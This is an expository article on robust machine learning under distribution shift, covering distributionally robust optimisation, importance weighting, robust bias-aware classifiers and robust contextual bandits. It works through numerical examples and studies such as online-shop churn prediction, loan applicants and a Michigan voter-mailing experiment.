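# Assuming too little or too much distribution shift in robust learning

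## What a learner assumes about the data it will meet

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The training data come from the source distribution, and the data in use come from the target distribution. A distribution lists everything that can turn up, with a probability for each. Robust learning methods prepare a model for a target that differs from its source. Nearly all of them need a figure for how much the two may differ, whether stated openly or implied by a setting. If that figure is too small, the model fails when the data change, but a figure that is too large makes the model predict less well than it could have, because it was prepared for changes that never come.

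*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online shop that faced two kinds of shift at once. The shop wanted to predict churn, meaning that a new customer makes no second purchase within a year. It trained its model on customers who first bought between January and September 2012, then used it on customers who first bought between October 2013 and February 2014. In October 2012, between those two periods, the shop had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, whereas no earlier offer had gone beyond 20% off.

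The promotion caused covariate shift by bringing in different kinds of customers. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the relation between the input and the label (the thing to predict, here whether the customer leaves) stays the same. On a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the customers' recorded features, those from before and after the promotion barely overlapped, though t-SNE can exaggerate such gaps. The promotion also caused concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label. In the 2012 data, customers who got large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but afterwards they were less likely to leave.

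Duan and colleagues scored the models by the chance that they rank a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed, so guessing scores 0.5. A neural network fell from 0.729 before the promotion to 0.676 after it, and a model built from decision trees fell from 0.736 to 0.686. Each model lost more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The figures do not separate the effect of the change in customers from the effect of the change in what a discount meant.

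Both models came from ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss measures how wrong each prediction is. As Duan and colleagues point out, this makes sense only if the target looks like the source, so ordinary training assumes zero shift. The usual test of a model relies on the same assumption. An analyst tests the model on a randomly chosen part of the data that was set aside, but that part also comes from the source, so a good score does not show how a promotion will affect the model's predictions.

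### Ambiguity sets and distances

A learner can assume something other than zero. The ambiguity set is the set of target distributions that the learner treats as possible (some papers say "uncertainty set"). Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, chooses the model whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

minimise over models θ: the maximum, over distributions Q in the ambiguity set, of E_Q[loss of θ]

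Here E_Q means the average when the data come from Q. Read from the inside out, the formula finds each model's average loss under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, then selects the model for which this loss is smallest.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two older approaches. If the ambiguity set holds a single distribution, the learner trusts that distribution. If it holds every distribution over the possible outcomes, the learner ignores all probabilities and plans for the worst possible outcome. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit Herbert Scarf as arguably the first to work between these extremes. In 1958 Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and let the ambiguity set hold every demand distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn,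 Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the weakness of such sets is that very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set includes some that ample past data would rule out.

Most later work therefore uses a ball containing all distributions within a fixed distance of the source distribution, or in practice of the training sample used in its place. The ball's radius is the size of the ambiguity set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, describe the radius as the largest departure from the source that the learner treats as plausible, and derive formal bounds on target loss from it. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the training sample, and robust learning is equivalent to ordinary training.

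A ball needs a notion of distance, and two are common. The KL divergence compares probabilities. For a distribution Q and a source P, with q(z) and p(z) the probabilities they give to outcome z, it is

KL(Q, P) = the sum over all z of q(z) · log(q(z) / p(z))

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. A KL ball around the empirical distribution therefore contains only reweightings of outcomes already seen. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary who can, within a limit, make some training examples count for more and others for less.

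The Wasserstein distance compares positions instead. Kuhn and colleagues liken the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other, where effort is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. If every customer spends 5 dollars more than before, the distance is 5. If only a tenth of them do, it is 0.5. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions with outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

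The online shop's records from before the promotion include no customers with an offer above 20% off, so no distribution in a KL ball around those records includes them either, whatever the radius. A Wasserstein ball contains distributions that include such customers if it is wide enough, but someone has to decide whether a difference of 5 dollars in spending counts as larger than a difference of 5 years in age.

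### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a population has two groups. Everyone in group A has outcome 0, everyone in group B has outcome 1, and B makes up 10% of the source. The learner cannot see who belongs to which group. It has to give one number, c, as its prediction for everybody, and its loss is the squared error. If B's share of the target is p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) · c² + p · (1 − c)² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

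The first term is the excess loss, which is a model's loss on the target distribution minus the lowest loss any allowed model could reach there. The second term, p(1 − p), is the loss of the best possible prediction, c = p, so no prediction can remove it.

Ordinary training assumes that B's share, p, is 10% and sets c = 0.1. A learner can instead guard against every share from 10% up to some bound. The expected loss is c² + p(1 − 2c), which rises with p when c is below one half. The worst share in the range is then the bound itself, and setting c equal to the bound minimizes the loss at that share. A learner that guards against shares up to 30% therefore picks c = 0.3.

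This rule stops at one half. At c = 0.5 the line is flat, and the loss is 0.25 whatever B's share turns out to be. When c is above one half, the line slopes downwards, the worst share becomes 10%, and the loss there exceeds 0.25. So for every bound beyond one half, the worst-case choice stays at 0.5, the one prediction whose loss does not depend on the share. Even a learner that treats a share of 90% as possible predicts 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar result from finance, where Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal proved that as the Wasserstein radius grows without limit, the best portfolio splits the money equally among all the assets, whatever the past returns were.

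Each bound on B's share corresponds to a radius. Raising the share from 10% to 30% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15, using natural logarithms, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, since a fifth of the population moves from outcome 0 to outcome 1. Raising it from 10% to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 0.51. A KL ball also contains some shares below 10%, but those shares never change the choice.

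The table gives the excess loss, (c − p)², for three assumptions and four true shares.

| Assumed upper bound on B's share | Prediction c | True share 10% | True share 30% | True share 50% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 50% or more | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |

If the true share is 30%, the learner that assumed no shift and the learner that assumed an unlimited shift each have an excess loss of 0.04. The first is over-aggressive, meaning that it assumed a smaller shift than the real one, and the second is over-conservative, meaning that it assumed a larger one. A learner with the right bound has no excess loss. The two losses are equal only because 30% is halfway between 10% and 50%.

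If no shift occurs, the unlimited guard raises the total loss sharply, from 0.09 to 0.25. This increase is called the price of robustness, the performance that a robust model gives up when the target is the same as the source. The phrase comes from the title of a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who gave planners a way to limit how many uncertain quantities a plan must withstand at once, so that protection would sacrifice less performance. Duan and colleagues compare the sacrifice to an insurance premium.

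The last column of the table shows the benefit of guarding against shift. If B's share rises to 90%, the excess loss is 0.64 for ordinary training and 0.16 for the unlimited guard. Whether this benefit justifies the extra loss when no shift occurs depends on how likely such a rise is. An ambiguity set can't represent that likelihood, because it only includes or excludes each distribution. Suppose the learner knew that the share would stay at 10% with probability 0.8 and rise to 30% with probability 0.2. The prediction with the lowest average excess loss would then be 0.14, far closer to ordinary training's 0.1 than to the worst-case choice of 0.3. The case for DRO is strongest when nobody can justify probabilities like these, or when a single bad outcome would be ruinous.

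Rahimian and Mehrotra mention two alternatives to minimising the worst-case loss over an ambiguity set. The optimistic criterion minimises the loss under the most favourable distribution in the set, and a compromise by Leonid Hurwicz uses a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With shares from 10% to 100% allowed, the optimistic criterion picks c = 1, which is best if everyone belongs to B. If the true share is 30%, this choice has an excess loss of 0.49.

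A learner can be over-conservative in a second way, by guarding against a kind of shift that does not occur. Suppose it prepares for B's share to rise to 30%, but the share falls to 5%. Its excess loss is then 0.0625, compared with 0.0025 for ordinary training. A badly chosen ball can also give too little protection. In some of the Wasserstein balls that Blanchet and colleagues present, moving an input has a finite cost but changing its label has an infinite one. Outcome 1 then keeps its 10% share at every radius, so no such ball contains the target in which the share is 30%.

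### Why source data cannot give the size of the shift

A million records from the source would be enough to estimate B's share there as 10%, to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they can't be used to predict the target share next year. The learner would have collected the same records whether that share was going to be 10%, 30% or 90%, so no calculation on them can determine which it will be. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning from training data alone under an arbitrary, unknown shift "hopeless" in general.

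More source data do solve the problem of overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of a small sample that don't reflect the distribution it came from. DRO is a remedy for both overfitting and shift, but the two uses call for different radii. Li and colleagues observe that most guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. That suits sampling error, which also shrinks, but a shift of 20 percentage points stays the same size however many records the learner has. Tuning the radius on held-out source data doesn't account for shift either. With plenty of records in the two-group example, this method would select c = 0.1 every time, because there is no shift between the training and held-out parts of the source data.

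A learner without labels from the target cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there unless its assumptions about the shift determine how labels relate to inputs in the target. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, even for a learner that knows the whole source distribution and the exact frequency of every input in the target.

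The two-group example shows the difficulty if each person also carries a visible mark, one that 90% of group B and 10% of group A have. In the source, 18% of people have the mark, and half of those belong to B. The learner then sees that 34% of people in the target have it. Two explanations fit:

- The habits of each group are the same as before and B has grown. For 34% of people to have the mark, B's share must have risen to 30%. This is label shift, in which the labels change in frequency while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. Someone with the mark now belongs to B with a probability of 79%.
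- The mark has become more common, but it means what it always did, and half of those who have it belong to B. This is covariate shift, and it puts B's share at about 18%.

Counting marks cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. Garg and colleagues give an example of the same form with overlapping bell curves, in which every classifier's error rate differs between the two explanations. A method that estimates the error correctly under one explanation must therefore get it wrong under the other.

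A large shift does not always do harm. If the learner in the example could see the groups themselves, it would predict 0 for A and 1 for B, and its error would not rise if B's share went from 10% to 90%. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) notes that many models do well on targets considerably different from their training data, while most theory bounds the target loss by the distance between the two distributions. The paper instead assumes that the source and target share some underlying structure, and works out when source data suffice, when the learner also needs unlabelled target data, and when it needs target labels. This result is consistent with the impossibility arguments, since the assumed structure is itself knowledge about the shift.

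The assumed size of the shift therefore has to come from something other than the source sample, such as outside knowledge. Sutter and colleagues describe a heart-disease study that includes too many elderly men, although the researchers know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. In another of their examples, a manufacturer expects demand to fall by at least a known percentage as a recession begins. Their method finds the distribution closest to the source in KL divergence among all those that agree with the known fact, and centres the ball on it. In the two-group example, knowing that B will make up at least a quarter of the target would move B's share at the centre of the ball from 10% to 25%. Even with a radius of zero, the learner would then choose c = 0.25, and its excess loss at a true share of 30% would be 0.0025 instead of 0.04.

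Records from several past environments, such as other regions or years, can also help choose a radius if the next change resembles the earlier ones. Labelled data from the target are the most direct evidence but tend to arrive late. The online shop's definition of churn meant it had to wait a year after each first purchase to learn whether the customer had left.

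## Classifying inputs the training data barely cover

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) mentions a difficulty banks face in predicting who will repay a loan. A bank has an application form from everyone who applies, but repayment records only for the people it lent to. Past borrowers are the source and all applicants are the target. If the bank based its decisions on the form alone, people with identical forms are equally likely to repay whether or not they got a loan, so the shift from borrowers to applicants is a covariate shift.

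The bank can measure this shift because it has inputs from both distributions. But it doesn't know how often people repay in groups it has rarely or never lent to, so it has to assume how far the patterns among its borrowers extend to those groups.

### Importance weighting

The standard method is importance weighting, which counts each source example more heavily the more common its input is in the target:

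w(x) = target density at x / source density at x

A density plays the part of a probability for inputs that vary continuously. The learner then picks the model with the lowest weighted average loss. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit the method to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira and show why it is right on average. Writing p_S and p_T for the source and target densities,

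E_source[w(x) · loss] = sum over x of p_S(x) · (p_T(x) / p_S(x)) · loss at x = E_target[loss]

The source density cancels, so with enough data the weighted loss approaches the true target loss, as long as every input that can appear in the target can also appear in the source.

The method can fail badly when data are limited. Suppose 10% of past borrowers are self-employed, compared with 50% of applicants. Each self-employed borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each employee a weight of about 0.56, so among 100 borrowers the 10 who are self-employed carry half the total weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of records by the average squared weight. That average is 2.8 here, so the 100 weighted records provide about as much information as 36 unweighted ones.

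If only 1% of borrowers are self-employed, their weight is 50, and 100 records have an effective sample size of about 4. A sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of including no self-employed borrowers. If it includes exactly one, that person's history largely determines the prediction for half of all applicants. If that person repaid, the model may predict repayment for self-employed applicants with great confidence.

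The guarantees that Cortes and colleagues prove depend on the same average squared weight, also known as the second moment of the weights:

E_source[w(x)²] = sum over x of p_T(x)² / p_S(x)

The second moment of the weights, E_source[w²], has to be finite. If the weights are also bounded, the gap between the weighted loss on n examples and the true target loss shrinks roughly as the square root of E_source[w²]/n. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on the second moment is not due to a loose proof. If the weights are unbounded but their second moment is finite, the gap still shrinks, though the proven rate is slower.

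For two bell curves, the weights have a finite second moment only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues ran a simulation on either side of that threshold. The classifier's error fell quickly as the training set grew when the ratio was 0.75, but it was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples when the ratio was 0.3. More data help little in such cases because the largest weight grows with the sample. If the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target has one of 10 around the same centre, the largest of 1,000 weights is roughly 90, while an example at the centre has a weight of 0.1.

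One remedy is to cap the weights. In the same paper's simulation, capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues expect caps to help less when large weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when they come from errors in estimating that difference.

Another remedy raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives ordinary training, a power of 1 gives full importance weighting, and a power of one half turns a weight of 50 into about 7. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) explain in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that the best power depends on unknowns such as how noisy the labels are and how badly the model's form fits the truth. For a linear model of the correct form, every power converges to the same answer as the sample grows, so weighting only adds noise. If the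 form is wrong, a power below 1 can leave a lasting error. Their method averages the models from a range of powers, and in their simulations it often predicted better than rules that pick a single power.

Large weights also make it harder to choose a model's settings. A learner can estimate the target loss by weighting the losses on held-out source data, but this estimate is as unstable as the weighted training loss. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, correct it using the fact that the weights average 1 in the long run. If the weights in a sample average 1.3, the estimated loss is probably too high, and the correction subtracts a multiple of the extra 0.3. In the 10% of their 100,000 artificial datasets with the most widely spread weights, choosing settings with the uncorrected estimate led to much higher target losses,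 which the correction prevented.

All these methods need the ratio of the two densities, which the learner usually has to estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for ratios with no upper limit, and reports that much earlier work assumed either that the ratio has a limit or that the learner knows it exactly. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses a method that adds a preliminary model of the labels to cancel the leading error from a badly estimated ratio. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reduces each input to a few learned features before computing the ratio. Inputs with the same features then share one averaged weight, which makes extreme weights more moderate.

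### A classifier that assumes the worst about unseen labels

Even with better weights, the bank has no evidence about applicants unlike any of its borrowers. A weighted model still applies its fitted pattern to them, often with high confidence. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) introduces the robust bias-aware classifier, whose predictions become less certain where source data are sparser.

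The method is a game between two players. The first chooses a probability for each label at each input. An adversary then chooses the true label probabilities to maximize the first player's loss on the target inputs. The adversary's choice must reproduce certain statistics of the source data, such as the share of borrowers who repaid and the average income of those who did. The ambiguity set thus contains distributions with the known target inputs and any labels consistent with those statistics. Some methods instead treat the target inputs as unknown and guard against the worst reweighting of the source. The size of the ambiguity set here depends on the chosen statistics, not on a radius.

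The game uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, a uniform guess between two labels always has a loss of 1. A prediction of 90% has a loss of 0.15 if it is right and 3.3 if it is wrong.

Under this loss, the first player's best strategy is to predict the same probabilities that the adversary chooses. The expected loss then equals the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the labels are equally likely. The game therefore reduces to finding the label probabilities that reproduce the source statistics and have the highest entropy on the target inputs. To match those statistics, the solution makes confident predictions mainly where source examples are common and target inputs are rare, since certainty there hardly lowers the entropy on the target.

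For two labels, the solution is

probability of label 1 at x = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x) · s(x)))

Here s(x) is the difference between the scores of the two labels, computed from the input's features as in logistic regression. The multiplier r(x) is the source density divided by the target density, which is the inverse of the importance weight. The table shows the effect of r(x) when s(x) is 2.

| Source density divided by target density | Importance weight | Probability of the favoured label |
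|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 0 | no finite weight | 0.50 |

If an input is ten times as common in the target as in the source, importance weighting counts a training example there ten times, whereas the robust classifier's prediction is close to a coin toss. For a given set of scores, the multiplier the robust classifier applies to them changes only its confidence, not the label it favours, unless the multiplier is zero.

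The algorithm fits the scores without target labels or weighted losses, adjusting them until the model's average statistics on the source inputs match the observed ones. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) note in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* that, with high probability, the classifier's log loss on the target is then at most the entropy of its own predictions. For two labels, that entropy is at most 1 bit. A learner with accurate densities and source statistics should therefore do at least as well as a uniform guess.

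A classifier that matches too few statistics is more cautious than necessary. In one artificial example from the same paper, a classifier that matched only simple averages had a target log loss of 0.74. Also matching the averages of squares and cubes lowered the loss to 0.53, because the adversary had fewer labellings to choose from.

### A scale from pessimistic to optimistic

Liu and Ziebart also proved that importance weighting is a special case of their game. The robust classifier requires the adversary to match the statistics on the source inputs. If the adversary must instead match them on the target inputs, using values estimated by reweighting the source data, the multiplier becomes 1 everywhere and the solution is the model with the lowest importance-weighted log loss. Importance weighting therefore amounts to assuming that the reweighted source statistics hold in full across the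 target, however few examples they come from.

A second paper by the pair, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), makes the cases in between explicit. The learner specifies a third input distribution and assumes that the source statistics hold across it. The multiplier is this distribution's density divided by the target density. Setting the third distribution equal to the source gives the original robust classifier, which the paper calls the most conservative choice, and setting it equal to the target gives importance weighting, the most aggressive.

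For the earlier input, whose source density is a tenth of its target density and whose score difference is 2, the probability of the favoured label is 0.55 at the conservative end, 0.88 at the aggressive end, and 0.73 if the third density is half the target density. As the third distribution broadens towards the target, the region of near-even predictions shrinks. In a simulation with 100 data points, some of them mislabelled, broadening the third distribution at first lowered the log loss on the target, but extending it all the way to the target raised the loss again.

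### When caution helped and when it did not

In their 2014 paper, Liu and Ziebart compared the robust classifier with ordinary logistic regression and importance-weighted logistic regression. They used four datasets from the public University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository: poisonous and edible mushrooms, car evaluations, finished tic-tac-toe games, and nursery school applications. From each dataset they drew 50 biased source samples, concentrated on randomly chosen kinds of input, and 50 unbiased target samples.

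The robust classifier's average log loss was significantly below 1 on all four datasets. The two other methods had average losses significantly above 1 on the mushroom, car and tic-tac-toe data, so their predicted probabilities were worse than uniform guesses. On the Nursery data, however, both predicted better than the robust classifier.

Without heavy regularisation, a penalty that pulls predictions towards uniform, the competing methods often had extremely high losses. Tuning the penalty properly would have required target labels. Log loss also favours the robust classifier, because it punishes confident mistakes severely and the classifier minimises worst-case log loss. The results show that the classifier's probabilities were safer, but not that it chose the correct label more often.

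On the Nursery data, the patterns in the biased samples did hold for the rest of the inputs, and the robust classifier's probabilities were less accurate because it discounted those patterns. In the earlier example, with a density ratio of 0.1 and a score difference of 2, the robust classifier loses 0.86 when the favoured label is correct, compared with 0.18 for a model that uses the full score. When the favoured label is wrong, the robust classifier loses 1.15 and the other model loses 3.07. Using the full score therefore gives a lower average loss if the favoured label is correct for more than about 74% of such inputs. The source labels could not have shown in advance whether the Nursery data would exceed that threshold, because this depends on the labels of inputs that the source samples rarely contained.

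The robust classifier in one test from Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper was more cautious than the available data required. The task was to sort documents into six topics using machine translations of the same text. The training data consisted of English and French versions, and the target data consisted of German and French versions. Ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression had log losses of 11.04 and 10.39, far worse than the 2.58 of a uniform guess over six topics. The robust classifier avoided such large losses, but its score of 2.44 was only slightly better than guessing.

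The robust classifier had treated all the features as one block, so the change from English to German made the whole document look unfamiliar, even though the French features had not shifted. A version that discounted each group of features only for its own shift scored 1.88. Learners can often tell which features have shifted without labels, by comparing each feature's distribution in the source and target.

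### Weighting both the source and the target

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two approaches by capping the weight of each source example and reducing confidence at the target inputs where the cap applies. For a cap C, the two quantities are

weight of a source example at x = the smaller of p_T(x)/p_S(x) and C

confidence multiplier at x = the smaller of C · p_S(x)/p_T(x) and 1

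If the cap C is 2, an example with an importance weight of 10 gets a weight of 2, and the model multiplies its score for that example by 0.2. A score difference of 2 then gives a probability of 0.60. An input with an importance weight below 2 keeps that weight, and the model does not reduce its confidence. A cap above the largest weight gives ordinary importance weighting, and a cap below the smallest gives the robust classifier, up to a constant that the fitted scores absorb.

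Lowering the cap makes the estimates steadier, but the model then makes confident predictions for a smaller part of the target. If the largest importance weight is 10, a cap of 2 reduces the estimation error in the paper's bound as much as 25 times as many examples would. To set the cap without target labels, Segovia-Martín and colleagues compute the worst-case loss under each candidate cap and choose the cap with the lowest. This worst-case loss is at least approximately an upper limit on the true target loss, and in their tests the chosen cap performed nearly as well as the best one found by searching.

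At least one of the new method's two versions had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in 17 of 21 scenarios. On the smaller datasets, many of the differences were no larger than the variation between random splits. The gains were much clearer on newsgroup posts, where the training and target data came from different periods. When the task was to distinguish posts about computers from posts about politics and religion, the new method's error was 11%, compared with 34% to 40% for the others. The results support adjusting the classifier's caution for each input, though the method still depends on the covariate shift assumption and usually on estimated weights.

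### Pessimism relative to the source classifier

Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, make no assumption about how the source and target are related. They begin with the source classifier, the one that ordinary training produces, and change it only if the change would reduce the loss under every possible labelling of the target inputs. Their method solves

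minimise over classifiers h: the maximum, over labellings q of the target inputs, of (loss of h under q − loss of the source classifier under q)

Keeping the source classifier makes the difference in loss zero for every labelling, so the solution's worst difference is at most zero. Since the true labels are one of the possible labellings, the new classifier's loss on them is no higher than the source classifier's.

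In the earlier two-group example, where the source classifier predicts 0.1 for everyone, this method keeps that prediction. Raising it, say to 0.3, would increase the loss if every target label were 0, and lowering it would increase the loss if every target label were 1. Worst-case training with no limit on the shift would instead produce a prediction of 0.5.

The method can improve on the source classifier when that classifier's output falls outside the range of possible labels. A linear model trained on labels of 0 and 1 might output 1.7 for an input far from the source data. If the learner can lower that output to 1 without changing the others, the squared loss on that input falls from 0.49 to 0 when the true label is 1, and from 2.89 to 1 when it is 0. Outputs of 1.7 and 1 both predict label 1, so the number of mistakes does not change.

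As that example suggests, the guarantee applies to the loss that the method minimises, not to the error rate. It also covers only the target inputs available during training, so the loss could be worse on a new batch from the same target. For discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to the inputs of each class, Kouw and Loog prove that the loss is strictly lower than the source classifier's. The proof requires a continuous target distribution and more distinct examples than features in every class. But this loss also measures how well the bell curves describe the inputs, so moving the curves to where the target inputs are can lower it without improving the predicted labels.

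Kouw and Loog tested the method on heart-disease records from Hungary, Switzerland, California and Ohio, using each place as the source for each of the others, for a total of 12 pairings. The places differed by much more than covariate shift. In Ohio 46% of the patients had heart disease, compared with 93% in Switzerland, and some hospitals had left many measurements unrecorded. The least-squares version of the method averaged 0.73 on the ranking score used for the online shop, on which guessing gives 0.5. The robust bias-aware classifier averaged 0.53 and a popular form of importance weighting averaged 0.51.

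The least-squares version did well largely by staying close to the source classifier. In most of the pairings, its squared error equalled the source classifier's to three decimal places. With Ohio as the source and Switzerland as the target, both had an error of 1.449, while a classifier trained on the Swiss labels reached 0.213. The method avoided the harm that false assumptions caused in rival methods, but it achieved almost none of the possible improvement.

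A learner with some labelled target data can get a different kind of protection. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, propose a method that fits a classifier with the help of source data and then checks it on separate target examples. If the check fails, the method uses target data alone. Under their assumptions about the target, the method's error shrinks nearly as fast as that of a learner that uses only target data, even if the source is misleading.

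They also calculate how much a source can contribute when its best dividing line between the classes may be tilted relative to the target's. Up to a constant factor, m source examples are worth

m · s² / (1 + m · t²)

target examples, where s measures how strongly the source labels point in the target's direction and t is the largest tilt that the learner allows for. With s = 1 and t = 0.1, a thousand source examples are worth about 91 target examples, and a million are worth about 100. A learner that allows for half as much tilt raises that ceiling to 400, but the extra value is real only if the tilt is in fact that small.

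## Choosing letters to send to voters in a new city

An election campaign has to choose among several letters to send to voters, and its records show only how each voter responded to the letter they received. Problems like this, where the learner sees only the outcome of the action taken, are called contextual bandits. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that uses records from some cities to choose letters for another. The shift can include more than the covariate shift in the bank's case, because people in the new city may also respond differently to the same letter.

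The data come from an experiment that Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer ran in Michigan before the August 2006 primary. The data cover 180,002 voters, each from a different household, in 101 cities. The experimenters picked one of five actions at random for each voter.

| Action | What the voter received | Share of voters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No letter | 10 in 18 | 0.30 |
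| Civic | A reminder to do their civic duty | 2 in 18 | 0.32 |
| Monitored | A notice that researchers would check whether they voted | 2 in 18 | 0.34 |
| Self History | The household's past voting records, and notice of a follow-up letter | 2 in 18 | 0.36 |
| Neighbors | The same records for the household and its neighbours, who would also learn whether the voter took part this time | 2 in 18 | 0.38 |

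The reward is 1 if the person votes and 0 if not, minus the cost of the action. Without costs, the Neighbors letter would be the best choice for the population as a whole, since it applies the most social pressure. Si, Blanchet and colleagues therefore set each cost close to the average turnout under that action, so even sending nothing has a cost of 0.30. They described the costs as artificial in a talk on the study, *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2021). With these costs, every action has an average reward near zero, so a learner gains mainly by matching letters to the people they influence.

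The learner outputs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each voter. Here the policy is a small decision tree that selects one of the five actions based on two yes-or-no questions about the voter's birth year, sex, household size or voting record in six earlier elections. A new city can differ from the training cities in these features, which is covariate shift. It can also differ in traits missing from the records, such as occupation and education, which can cause concept shift.

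### Finding the worst case in a KL ball

Ordinary policy learning picks the tree with the highest average reward in the training cities. It estimates a tree's average from the voters who happened to receive the action the tree would have chosen, weighting each by one over the probability of that action. A voter who received nothing has a weight of 1.8, and one who received a letter has a weight of 9. This is importance weighting again, except that the weights are known exactly because the experimenters set the probabilities.

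The robust version applies DRO to rewards, with a KL ball of radius δ around the source distribution P, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the ball is highest. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but finding a policy's lowest expected reward reduces to a search over a single number. Take one policy and call its reward Y. For any positive number α, define a tilted distribution R that makes low rewards more common than they are in the source:

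R(z) = P(z) · exp(−Y(z)/α) / M, where M = E_P[exp(−Y/α)]

A smaller α tilts the distribution further. Putting R into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any distribution Q in the ball,

E_Q[Y] = α · KL(Q, R) − α · log M − α · KL(Q, P)

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the first term can only lower the right-hand side. Inside the ball KL(Q, P) is at most δ. Therefore

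E_Q[Y] ≥ −α · log E_P[exp(−Y/α)] − α · δ

This holds for every α, so the largest value of the right-hand side is a floor under the expected reward. The floor is exact if some α puts R at a divergence of exactly δ from P, because choosing Q = R then turns both inequalities into equalities. If δ is too large for any α to do so, the worst case is the lowest reward that can occur. In either case the worst-case value is

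the maximum, over α > 0, of −α · log E_P[exp(−Y/α)] − α · δ

This is the dual of the original problem. All of its averages are over the source, so the learner can estimate them from the weighted records. The algorithm of Blanchet and colleagues alternates between finding the best tree for the current α and finding the best α for the current tree. It can stop at a policy that neither step improves, even if a better policy exists.

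They also prove that, under their assumptions about the rewards, the gap between the learned policy's worst-case value and the best attainable one shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of records. Their bound does not depend on δ, so guarding against a larger shift does not require more data. But the theorem applies to a δ that has already been chosen, and a policy that nearly attains the best worst-case value for a δ of 0.1 can still do badly in a city at a divergence of 0.3.

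### Why a cautious policy prefers the least variable action

The dual has a simple solution when rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In that case log E_P[exp(−Y/α)] equals −μ/α + σ²/(2α²), and the quantity to maximise becomes

μ − σ²/(2α) − αδ

The maximum is at α = σ/√(2δ), where the worst-case value is

μ − σ · √(2δ)

Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while another has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

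| Radius δ | Worst-case value, mean 0.30 and deviation 0.8 | Worst-case value, mean 0.20 and deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.187 | 0.172 |
| 0.014 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.137 |
| 0.2 | −0.206 | 0.074 |

The more variable action loses its lead once δ passes about 0.014. At that radius the adversary can lower either action's mean by a sixth of its standard deviation, which is 0.133 for the variable action and only 0.033 for the steady one. As δ grows further, differences in the means matter less, and the learner eventually picks whichever action has the smallest standard deviation.

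This preference depends on an assumption built into the KL ball, that an action's average can fall further if individual responses to it are noisier. But noise among the people of one city is not evidence that the average will differ in the next. A letter could sway some voters and not others, and still raise turnout by the same amount in every city.

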